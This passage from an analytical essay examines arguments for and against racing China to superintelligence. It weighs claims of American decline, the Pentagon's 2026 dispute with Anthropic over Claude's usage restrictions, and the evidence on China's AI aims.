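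The timing is dangerous too. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer when China can see that it has lost, hoping to avoid a last desperate attack. But he also expects a short period in which the side that is behind has a strong incentive to disable its rival's superintelligence clusters before the gap becomes irreversible. These moments could easily coincide. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. He argues that a large lead gives Americans time but could also make China think its chance to act is running out.

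The best reply is to start negotiating before anyone has won, because a limited agreement made now would not require either side to trust a victor. Amodei moved in this direction in September 2026, when he included coordination with authoritarian governments in the plan. In his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

He wants that cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", but the two aims are in tension. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". One newspaper article doesn't prove that Beijing would reject a deal. Still, the controls that give the United States time to work on safety also give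 China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose of the talks.

### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". According to the September essay, a Chinese lead would threaten the world because Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and because China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

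Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories. Drones need minerals, energy, engineers and trained military units as well as software. A lead matters when it lasts beyond the next model release and lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

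Aschenbrenner's chapter supplies many of the steps that Amodei leaves out. In his account, robots automate the factories, so the leader outproduces its rival as well as out-inventing it. This answers Bauschard's point about minerals and factories if the industrial explosion happens quickly. If it doesn't, the comparison with the Gulf War is weak, because the coalition's soldiers already had weapons that were decades ahead, while the AI leader would only have models that were a year or two ahead. Aschenbrenner himself says we don't know the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down.

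Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI will escape human control but assuming that China's will obey its government. The passage Bauschard quotes allows for two possibilities, that Chinese developers fail to control their systems or that they succeed and use them for domination. Both would be bad, so the argument is consistent. It would be inconsistent to assume that American systems would stay under control merely because Americans had built them first, but spending the lead on safety is meant to avoid relying on that assumption.

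Another objection concerns China's intentions. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Americans should ask whether a government is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home, and criticises Amodei for ignoring how one country's defensive measures can frighten another. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and claims that describing AI as a national security contest helps to create one. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone. But he concludes from their record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, that nobody should take the chance. Most of that record concerns people whom Beijing regards as its own citizens, so it is good evidence of how the Chinese government would treat people under its control, but much weaker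 evidence that it would try to conquer the rest of the world.

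## The argument from national decline, and its reversal

Premise 4 of the rival-threat argument requires the home state to use a lead better than its rival would, so the argument depends on the home state's own condition as well as on China's record. An *argument from decline* uses the claim that the home state has departed from its founding principles to support a conclusion about whether it should lead in AI.

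People draw different conclusions from claims of national decline. Some think the country and its engineers have lost a shared purpose, and that building AI for the state would restore it (renewal). Others admit that the state has faults but say the rival is worse (the comparative form). Someone who thinks the state is losing its checks on power can conclude that nobody should trust it with a decisive lead (the reversal). In each case, the claim about decline doesn't by itself establish how fast to build.

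### Renewal

Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska make the fullest case for renewal in *The Technological Republic* (February 2025). Karp co-founded and runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is a senior executive there. The book begins, "Silicon Valley has lost its way." It then traces the American software industry to an early twentieth-century partnership between young technology companies and the government, and says the industry's scientists and engineers wanted to use the most powerful technology of their age on problems of national importance (reproduced in Anderson Layman's Blog, *Opening paragraphs*, 2025).

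In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, Robbins lists some of the heroes of Karp and Zamiska's book, including J. Robert Oppenheimer of the Manhattan Project and J.C.R. Licklider, who funded early computing research at the Pentagon. Karp and Zamiska ask how an industry with such beginnings came to devote itself to photo-sharing apps.

Reviewers of *The Technological Republic* give different dates for Silicon Valley's turn away from government work. According to the website Prometheus Root, the Valley's ties to national defence eroded after the Vietnam War, and the cultural changes of the 1960s and 1970s sped this up. Rosado, in a review with the same title as the book, dates the turn from government work to consumer fads to the 2000s. Both could be right if attitudes changed first and the money followed a generation later.

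The authors blame this on both ambition and fear. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* quotes them saying that founders saw the United States as "a dying empire" whose decline must not hold back their own rise. Engineers chose the "perceived safety of building another app" because they feared the stigma of helping the military.

This claim concerns an elite's habits more than the Constitution. The book's golden age is the era of the Manhattan Project and the early Pentagon research programmes, not 1776. Robbins does find a similar idea from about 250 years earlier, that commerce has its best and most lasting value when it supports the nation, so the ideal is at least as old as the republic.

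Even some critics accept much of the diagnosis. Tanner Greer, in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, finds little to criticise in *The Technological Republic*'s description of Silicon Valley, though he says its critique "sticks to the shallows". Rosado finds the book convincing enough to force a reckoning over America's national purpose, and Kirkus Reviews describes it as a passionate call for a new culture. The historian Niall Ferguson, in an endorsement printed with the book, praises it as a manifesto for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI-enabled wars of the future.

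Conservatives disagree about the book. A reviewer for The American Conservative complains of the "hollowness" of its contrarian pose, because much of what it calls for was already happening. The Stargate Initiative, a $500 billion plan announced in January 2025 to expand America's AI infrastructure, was to cost more than ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. Robbins, who enjoyed the book's meandering, says that its four parts build towards the conclusion that Palantir is the answer to the world's problems. The authors' commercial interest is a reason to examine their proposed remedy separately from their account of decline, though it doesn't make that history wrong.

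A review on Cube Commons agrees that Silicon Valley has lost touch with civic purpose, but objects that Karp and Zamiska slide from there to the much stronger claim that the right way to restore the connection is a partnership with the national-security state. Engineers could also serve the public by writing software for hospitals or repairing the tax system.

To get from partnership to speed, Karp and Zamiska would need to show that working for the state restores a common purpose only if the state builds powerful AI as fast as it can. They come closest in a passage that Prometheus Root quotes, where they warn that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology but will proceed. That is a reason to hurry, but it is the rival-threat argument itself, and it would be just as strong if every engineer in California were already patriotic. If China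 were not a threat, the rest of the book would be a case for national service with no deadline. The decline they describe might explain why the United States is not racing hard enough, but it doesn't establish that the country should race.

A defender could reply that national projects unite people because they are urgent, and that Americans rallied to the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings partly because a rival might get there first. This reply has some merit, but it implies that the contest itself unites people. The country would then have to accept whatever loss of safety the contest brings in order to renew itself, which makes premise 6 relevant again.

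National renewal and an AI race can also happen separately. A government could give the country's best programmers a shared purpose by recruiting them to secure its power grid and water systems, without racing to build anything. Investors can put $500 billion into data centres without anyone agreeing on the nation's purpose. The founders who privately regarded America as a dying empire could race as hard as anybody, because they were after what the book calls "the new era's gold rush".

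### The rival is worse

According to Quillette (2025), Karp and Zamiska's book extends a charge that Peter Thiel, another co-founder of Palantir, made against Google. The Chinese Communist Party requires researchers in China to share their work with its army, so Thiel concluded that Google was content to help a foreign adversary in an AI arms race. He saw an "extreme strain of parochialism" from Wall Street to Silicon Valley that weakened the United States in its struggle for primacy and endangered liberal civilisation.

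Thiel was criticizing American companies, though, and the comparative form of the argument depends on admitting faults in the state. Aschenbrenner comes closer, because he defends democracy for its ability to correct mistakes, so his version still works if the government is often wrong.

The argument also holds if the United States declines a good deal, because its government could become much worse and still be clearly better than China's. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still classes the United States as Free, while the organisation has long classed China as Not Free. American decline is therefore a concession to critics and not a reason for speed. The case for speed rests entirely on the description of the rival.

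The argument is missing premise 5, that slowing down would hand China the lead, and premise 4, that the better government today would still be the better one after it had won. Thiel's charge against Google supplies neither. Aschenbrenner argues at length for premise 5 but offers little more than hope for premise 4.

### A state that is losing its checks

The reversal starts from a liberal account of decline, which holds that the division of power is the most important founding principle and that presidents have been escaping its limits. If that is right, a decisive lead in AI would give enormous power to an office that Congress and the courts already struggle to restrain.

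The most dramatic evidence comes from the latest annual report of the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), a Swedish research group, published on 17 March 2026 according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on how competitive their elections are and how well the rule of law, the courts, the legislature and civil liberties limit the government. The University of Gothenburg reports that the American score fell by 24 percent in one year and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. V-Dem says this decline is faster than any other democracy's in modern times and that power is rapidly concentrating in the presidency.

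The blog Blak and Black gives scores of roughly 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for the end of 2025. A 24 percent fall to 0.57 implies a score of about 0.75 for 2024, so a smaller decline had begun before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom worldwide, also found a decline, but a much smaller one. It gave the United States 32 out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties. The total of 81 was down from 84 the year before, which tied for the largest fall among the 88 countries rated Free, according to a Freedom House press release. HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* lists the reasons as weaker checks and balances, threats to nonviolent political speech and worse safeguards against corruption.

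V-Dem found a much steeper American decline than Freedom House did, partly because the two organisations measure different things. The decline V-Dem found was largest in the liberal part of its index, which includes limits on the executive. Freedom House gives more than half its points to civil liberties, which also cover matters such as religious belief, and the United States still does fairly well there. V-Dem's emphasis is more relevant to the reversal, because the worry is about a president whom nobody can stop.

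Both measures depend heavily on people's judgement, which is the main objection to them. V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate its institutions and combines their answers statistically. If most of those experts dislike a president or rely on alarming news, the score can fall further than the institutions have. Pew Research Center compared three evaluations, and all three showed American democracy weakening over the past decade, with notable declines in 2025. So the decline probably isn't just the product of one institute's raters, though experts at all three could share a bias. Freedom House may also have a grievance, since American funding cuts affected it, according to HeraldNet, but no government pays for its annual ratings.

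Besides objecting to the raters, a conservative can argue that voters elect the president but not the officials who run federal agencies, so a president who takes control of those agencies may be restoring accountability where the experts see a lost check. The indices also don't try to measure what Karp and Zamiska think the country has lost, so a nation could score 1.0 even if its best engineers all built photo apps.

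The figures are also out of date, because they describe 2025 and voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party in November 2026. That result shows that elections, one of the country's most important checks on power, still work.

Even if the decline is real, the reversal also depends on the premise that slowing AI development would leave the power in safer hands. That could be true if the checks recovered in the time gained, or if nobody worse took the lead meanwhile. A fall in an index doesn't show that either would happen. A state in decline could lose the lead to a state that never had any checks, and someone who fears that outcome would rather repair the courts and Congress than slow development.

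Amodei stops short of the reversal for roughly this reason. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), his January 2026 essay called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He recognizes the danger, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead, with limits on what their governments may do with AI. V-Dem and Freedom House provide evidence of decline, but their ratings of a country's democracy don't show who would lead in AI if that country slowed down.

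### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The same court order records a dispute in which the US government and Anthropic accused each other of betraying American principles. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

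The dispute was over who had the right to rule out the two uses. The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply-chain risk label to protect military systems from sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

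Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and said that the president and the people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Civilian control of the military is a founding principle, and a private company's veto over military operations would be hard to reconcile with it. But Americans have objected to government searches without good cause since before they had a Constitution, so Amodei also had a founding principle on his side when he said that AI can sometimes "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

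Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different statutes, and the results conflict:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
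| Was Claude a security risk? | No more than any other AI model of its kind | Yes, because its built-in restrictions might stop it working when needed |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied instead on how Anthropic trains Claude before installation. It noted that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that there had been a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin's order makes that evidence look weaker. The one refusal it describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the military operation.

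Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) attributes part of the difference to the statutes' wording. The appeals court held that the statute in its case covers a supplier who might "manipulate" a product, even without malice. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

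The courts disagree on motive, and the Pentagon's own documents support Lin's view. The memo behind the designation she struck down said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later the memo's author emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here", an unlikely message to send to a suspected saboteur.

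Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

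The dispute is awkward for the renewal argument. Anthropic had done much of what Karp and Zamiska ask of Silicon Valley by putting its best technology to work for national defence and passing an 18-month security vetting. Hegseth still promised to replace it with "a better and more patriotic service". He evidently thought patriotism required a supplier to accept any lawful order, and to get such a supplier he was willing to give up Claude's capabilities, which he had described to Anthropic as "exquisite". A government that cared only about speed would have kept the model and accepted two restrictions on things it said it had no plans to do.

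There is some support for the comparative form of the argument. An American company sued the US defence department, won in one court and kept talking to the White House about its next model. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same with its own government.

Supporters of the reversal can point to Lin's finding that the government illegally punished a company for its criticism during a dispute about spying on Americans. They can argue that officials who would do that over a contract might do worse with a decisive lead. But Lin also stopped the officials, and she agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The case also concerned a tool the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, so it is weak evidence of how officials would behave with a power that nobody could match.

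Neither side's solution is very good. "All lawful uses" protects Americans only as well as the law does, and Anthropic complained that the law had fallen behind. A company's terms of service stop protecting them once the Pentagon finds another supplier. Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, whether American laboratories sped up or slowed down.

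## The case that the threat is overstated, and the evidence on China's aims

Brose, Amodei and Karp disagree about much, but all three assume that China is trying to win. Their critics accept that China wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, but doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They think that race is mostly among American companies, whose leaders describe it to Washington as a contest with China. If the critics are right, premise 1 of the rival-threat argument fails for superintelligence.

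### An American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, was an early critic of talk of an AI race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) warned that both such talk and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely.

He went further in a May 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The fiction is that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, and he thinks people could make it come true by believing it. This claim is narrower than saying the two countries don't compete in AI, which would be hard to defend.

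Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He can therefore accept much of premise 3 while rejecting premise 1. That makes his view harder to dismiss as complacency, but it also means that a mistake about China could have very serious consequences.

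In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed with "When the Chips Are Down", a paper about who spread the story and why. Lu summarised the research in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The method is historical. Lu follows the argument from 2017 onwards through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and compares what people said about China with the policies they wanted and the contracts they won. These are some of her examples:

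| Who | The warning about China | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would put American companies behind | Less regulation, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal |
| Eric Schmidt's national commission, 2021 | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
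| Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger Pentagon AI budget; Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | A larger Pentagon AI budget; Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI | A trillion-dollar building programme; he then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres |

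Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Lu it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Appeals to China have helped build support for opposite policies. Biden officials used the race with China mainly to justify export controls, but under Trump, Lu writes, the same story supported a sharp turn towards deregulation.

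The research is good evidence of who made the rival-threat argument and who profited, but much weaker evidence that the argument caused the profits. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also improved greatly in those years, and the Pentagon could have wanted more of it for that reason alone.

The people in Lu's history didn't all want the same thing, either. Amodei lobbied for export controls that reduced American chip makers' sales. The officials who designed the controls included people from research centres that worried about AGI and received money from Open Philanthropy. Lu discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. Paul Triolo's account in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also puts less weight on commercial motives. He says that in 2021 and 2022 Washington worried about anyone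 misusing advanced AI, and that this later narrowed to a worry that one authoritarian state might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it.

Academics have made similar criticisms of the phrase "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature on it. The paper cites critics who think the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and hinders joint research and regulation.

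In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said that people in both countries use the idea of a race to advance their own objectives. He thought this happened more in the United States, but that the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China". If he is right, Chinese officials are more likely than Americans to take the competition for granted. That counts against the idea that only Americans think in terms of a race, but it doesn't show that the Chinese are racing for superintelligence.

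### Fear of China as an argument against regulation

The rival-threat argument has been most useful to people who oppose new rules. By 2023, the AI Now Institute was reporting its use against antitrust and data-privacy measures aimed at large American technology companies. The institute's later chapter, *AI Arms Race 2.0*, called the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them patronage from the US government and perhaps from others.

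In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this use of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

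Abiri's main example is the campaign to stop American states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson collect the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that month, said America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

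The campaign failed on 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Sacks's open secret evidently has limits, since nearly every senator who feared China voted to let the states keep regulating.

According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. The first and third assumptions correspond roughly to premises 3 and 6. Premise 5 depends on the second, because a rule that barely slows innovation can't make a country lose the race.

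He disputes the second assumption by arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation. His example is environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But one review he cites found only that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. His argument would still hold if regulation slowed innovation slightly.

### Interested speakers can be right

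A contractor who profits from fear of China may still be telling the truth about China. So "When the Chips Are Down" can't refute the rival-threat argument by showing who gains from it.

A company's interest in giving a warning affects how much anyone should learn from it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company would warn about China 95 percent of the time if China were racing to superintelligence and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after hearing the warning, put the chance that China is racing at about 51 percent. The company hasn't lied, but its warning is almost no evidence because the company would have been nearly as likely to give it if China were not racing.

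Some warnings contain claims that outsiders can check, such as Wang's figure for Chinese spending, whose accuracy doesn't depend on Scale AI's commercial interests. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Chinese chips were only "nanoseconds" behind American ones, people in both countries were sceptical, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley has China envy, and that reveals a lot about America* (2025).

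Some critics of race talk share much of the fear behind it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, accuses AI companies of "securitization", or presenting an issue as a threat to a nation's existence to justify extraordinary measures. But she believes that AI is too powerful to let a rival get ahead. She says companies could reasonably raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed and Washington were lagging, but in August 2024 she thought neither was true. Whether Beijing has since become fully committed depends on what China's leaders intend, what its companies are attempting, and how fast the state could change course. People often treat these as one question, but they have different answers.

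### What China's leaders say they want

China's leaders want to lead in AI. They have not withdrawn the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, and the same plan made integrating military and civilian AI work one of six main tasks. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, so how alarming the statement sounds in English depends on the translation.

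Two years later, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. According to the official account, he wanted China to become self-reliant in AI and to use its "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates resources on a strategic technology. He also wanted the work to focus on applications, and AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. American hawks and doves could both accurately quote parts of the speech to support their views.

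The policy that followed was mostly about applications. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It set targets for new kinds of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan included no deadline for AGI and no project to build superintelligence. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) likewise describes Chinese policy as broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

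In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Loke concludes from such evidence that Beijing prioritizes long-term development over superintelligence. Her article in The Wire China also reports "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks", including with the United States. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that while Washington and Silicon Valley race to reach AGI, Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI at scale.

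Some Chinese scholars describe their country's strengths in similar terms. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argues that China is relatively weak at original breakthroughs but excels at scaling and selling a technology once it exists. He calls the first going from 0 to 1 and the second going from 1 to 10. A government that believed this would have good reason to let someone else pay to develop the first superintelligence, then copy it.

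China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, show that Beijing will accept some commercial cost for control, but they don't slow the work that matters most for a race to superintelligence. They require companies to assess the security of public services that could influence opinion, and to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". But they exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous model for its own use without falling under them.

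China's diplomacy is also hard to interpret. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In September 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, again called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports. These proposals could come from a government that fears the technology, or from one that is behind and would like international rules to restrain the leader.

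The public record is good evidence that applications come first in Chinese policy. It is weaker evidence that the leaders have no interest in superintelligence, because a government could pursue both and announce only one. But the possibility of a secret project is not evidence that one exists. Anyone who claims that Xi has ordered a race to superintelligence needs positive evidence, and the published plans contain none.

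### What Chinese companies are trying to build

The threat advocates have a much better case about China's companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has since said that AGI is now his company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba beside Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes Alibaba's announcement as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical uses.

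A chief executive in Hangzhou or California may talk about superintelligence to impress investors and recruit engineers. But critics who discount Wu's statements for that reason cannot consistently treat Sam Altman's similar statements as proof that American companies are racing.

China's AI funding suggests a large industrial effort, though not a crash programme. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of finance over five years, covering everything from chips to robots. America's Stargate plan, by comparison, is for $500 billion. Werner also mentions a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund from May 2024. This money would be useful in a race to superintelligence, but a country would also spend it to put chips in its cars and AI in its hospitals.

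Distillation is better evidence of an attempt to catch up. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic competes with all three and wants tougher controls on them, so it has an interest in making the accusation, but other observations are consistent with it. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. American companies study their rivals too. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

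Distillation shows that these companies badly want models near the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about whether they want to go beyond it. Training on Claude's answers is a cheap way to reproduce much of what Claude can do, which is what a company needs if it wants a good model for factories and phones. It doesn't by itself give a company a way to build something better than Claude.

Chinese laboratories also give away many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive strategic advantage. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by the Global Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both from the summer of 2026, are close to the American frontier and free to download. A government that expected one of these laboratories to build a system that could secure such an advantage would be unlikely to let it post the latest version online, where the Pentagon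 could study it. Advocates of acceleration could answer that free models help a follower win customers and that China can stop releasing them at any time. This is a fair answer, but it still implies that Beijing doesn't yet treat the models as decisive weapons.

### What Chinese strategists fear

The clearest evidence of Chinese fear comes from military writing. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, covers the 140 articles in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. They were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics, usually at institutions with military ties.

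The study found that American success was a primary source of Chinese strategists' anxiety. They wrote very little about military AI until two American events. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many of them saw as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. The White House also published two AI strategy reports in 2016, and China's national plan followed in July 2017.

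Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote that most cited article, argued in 2016 that armies could catch up in mechanisation and, with time, in information technology, but that intelligent systems were different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he warned, because war might not allow the time. Chris Brose now gives Americans almost the same warning about China. Hu was writing about command systems, not superintelligence, but the fear of a permanent gap was present in Chinese military thinking long before Aschenbrenner made it popular in Washington.

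These writers mostly wanted China to catch up with the United States, not overtake it. They admired American AI and thought their own army was adopting the technology slowly. That undermines the claim, common in Washington at the time, that China had already pulled ahead. It is not very comforting, however, because an army that thinks it is falling behind also has a reason to hurry. (How such fears feed on each other is a subject of its own.)

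The study has limits that matter for 2026. Its sample stops in 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced Chinese military writing, and contains only public articles, which don't state the army's official position. People who write about military AI also tend to believe in it. Few of the 140 articles expressed doubts like those of Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who thought hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Officers who say their country is behind may be hoping for a bigger budget, as Palantir's executives were.

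An older study, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, found that Chinese scientists working towards more general AI knew it could be used in war. CSET did not rule out that their work would lead to AGI, but did not think it especially likely. For years, Chinese researchers have pursued more general AI and Chinese officers have wanted AI weapons, but neither amounts to a state project for superintelligence.

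### Could Beijing change course quickly?

A government's present intentions matter less if it can reverse them quickly, and Beijing could probably decide within a month to race for superintelligence. Xi faces no hostile legislature, the party has great influence over private companies, and the "whole-nation system" exists for this kind of mobilisation. The engineers, power stations and data centres that AI Plus needs would also be useful for building frontier models, so a country can make most of the preparations for a superintelligence race without deciding to enter it.

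Acquiring enough chips would take longer. Beijing could order Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors to pool their computing power, but the United States would still have 16 times as much. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have about three times as much as all of China. This is only a rough guide, because the real shares are unequal and companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. It suggests that a sudden Chinese project would begin well behind, although stolen models or new algorithms could still help it.

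American policy could also provoke the change in China's aims that Americans fear. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. A Chinese leader might also reasonably decide to start trying to build superintelligence if he heard every week that the first country to build it would rule the world, and saw the United States withholding the chips needed to do so.

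### How Chinese commentators hear calls to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 appeal to slow AI development tested how Beijing would react to such a proposal from an American. Commentators in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated it as an attempt to contain China. They attributed both the appeal and the opposite position, House Speaker Johnson's refusal of a moratorium, to anxiety about competition with China and a wish to preserve American dominance.

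Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that those struggling to keep their lead naturally want everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought companies were using safety as an excuse for huge investments that had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans expect other countries to treat them as Americans would treat others.

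Ma and Li make the same argument about Amodei that Lu and her co-authors make about Karp and Wang, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic might well gain from a slowdown, but AI might still be dangerous. The three men are also a poor sample of Chinese opinion. A state newspaper chose them, and the two whose employers it named work on trade, not AI safety. Still, Amodei made it easy to interpret him as they did by asking for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay.

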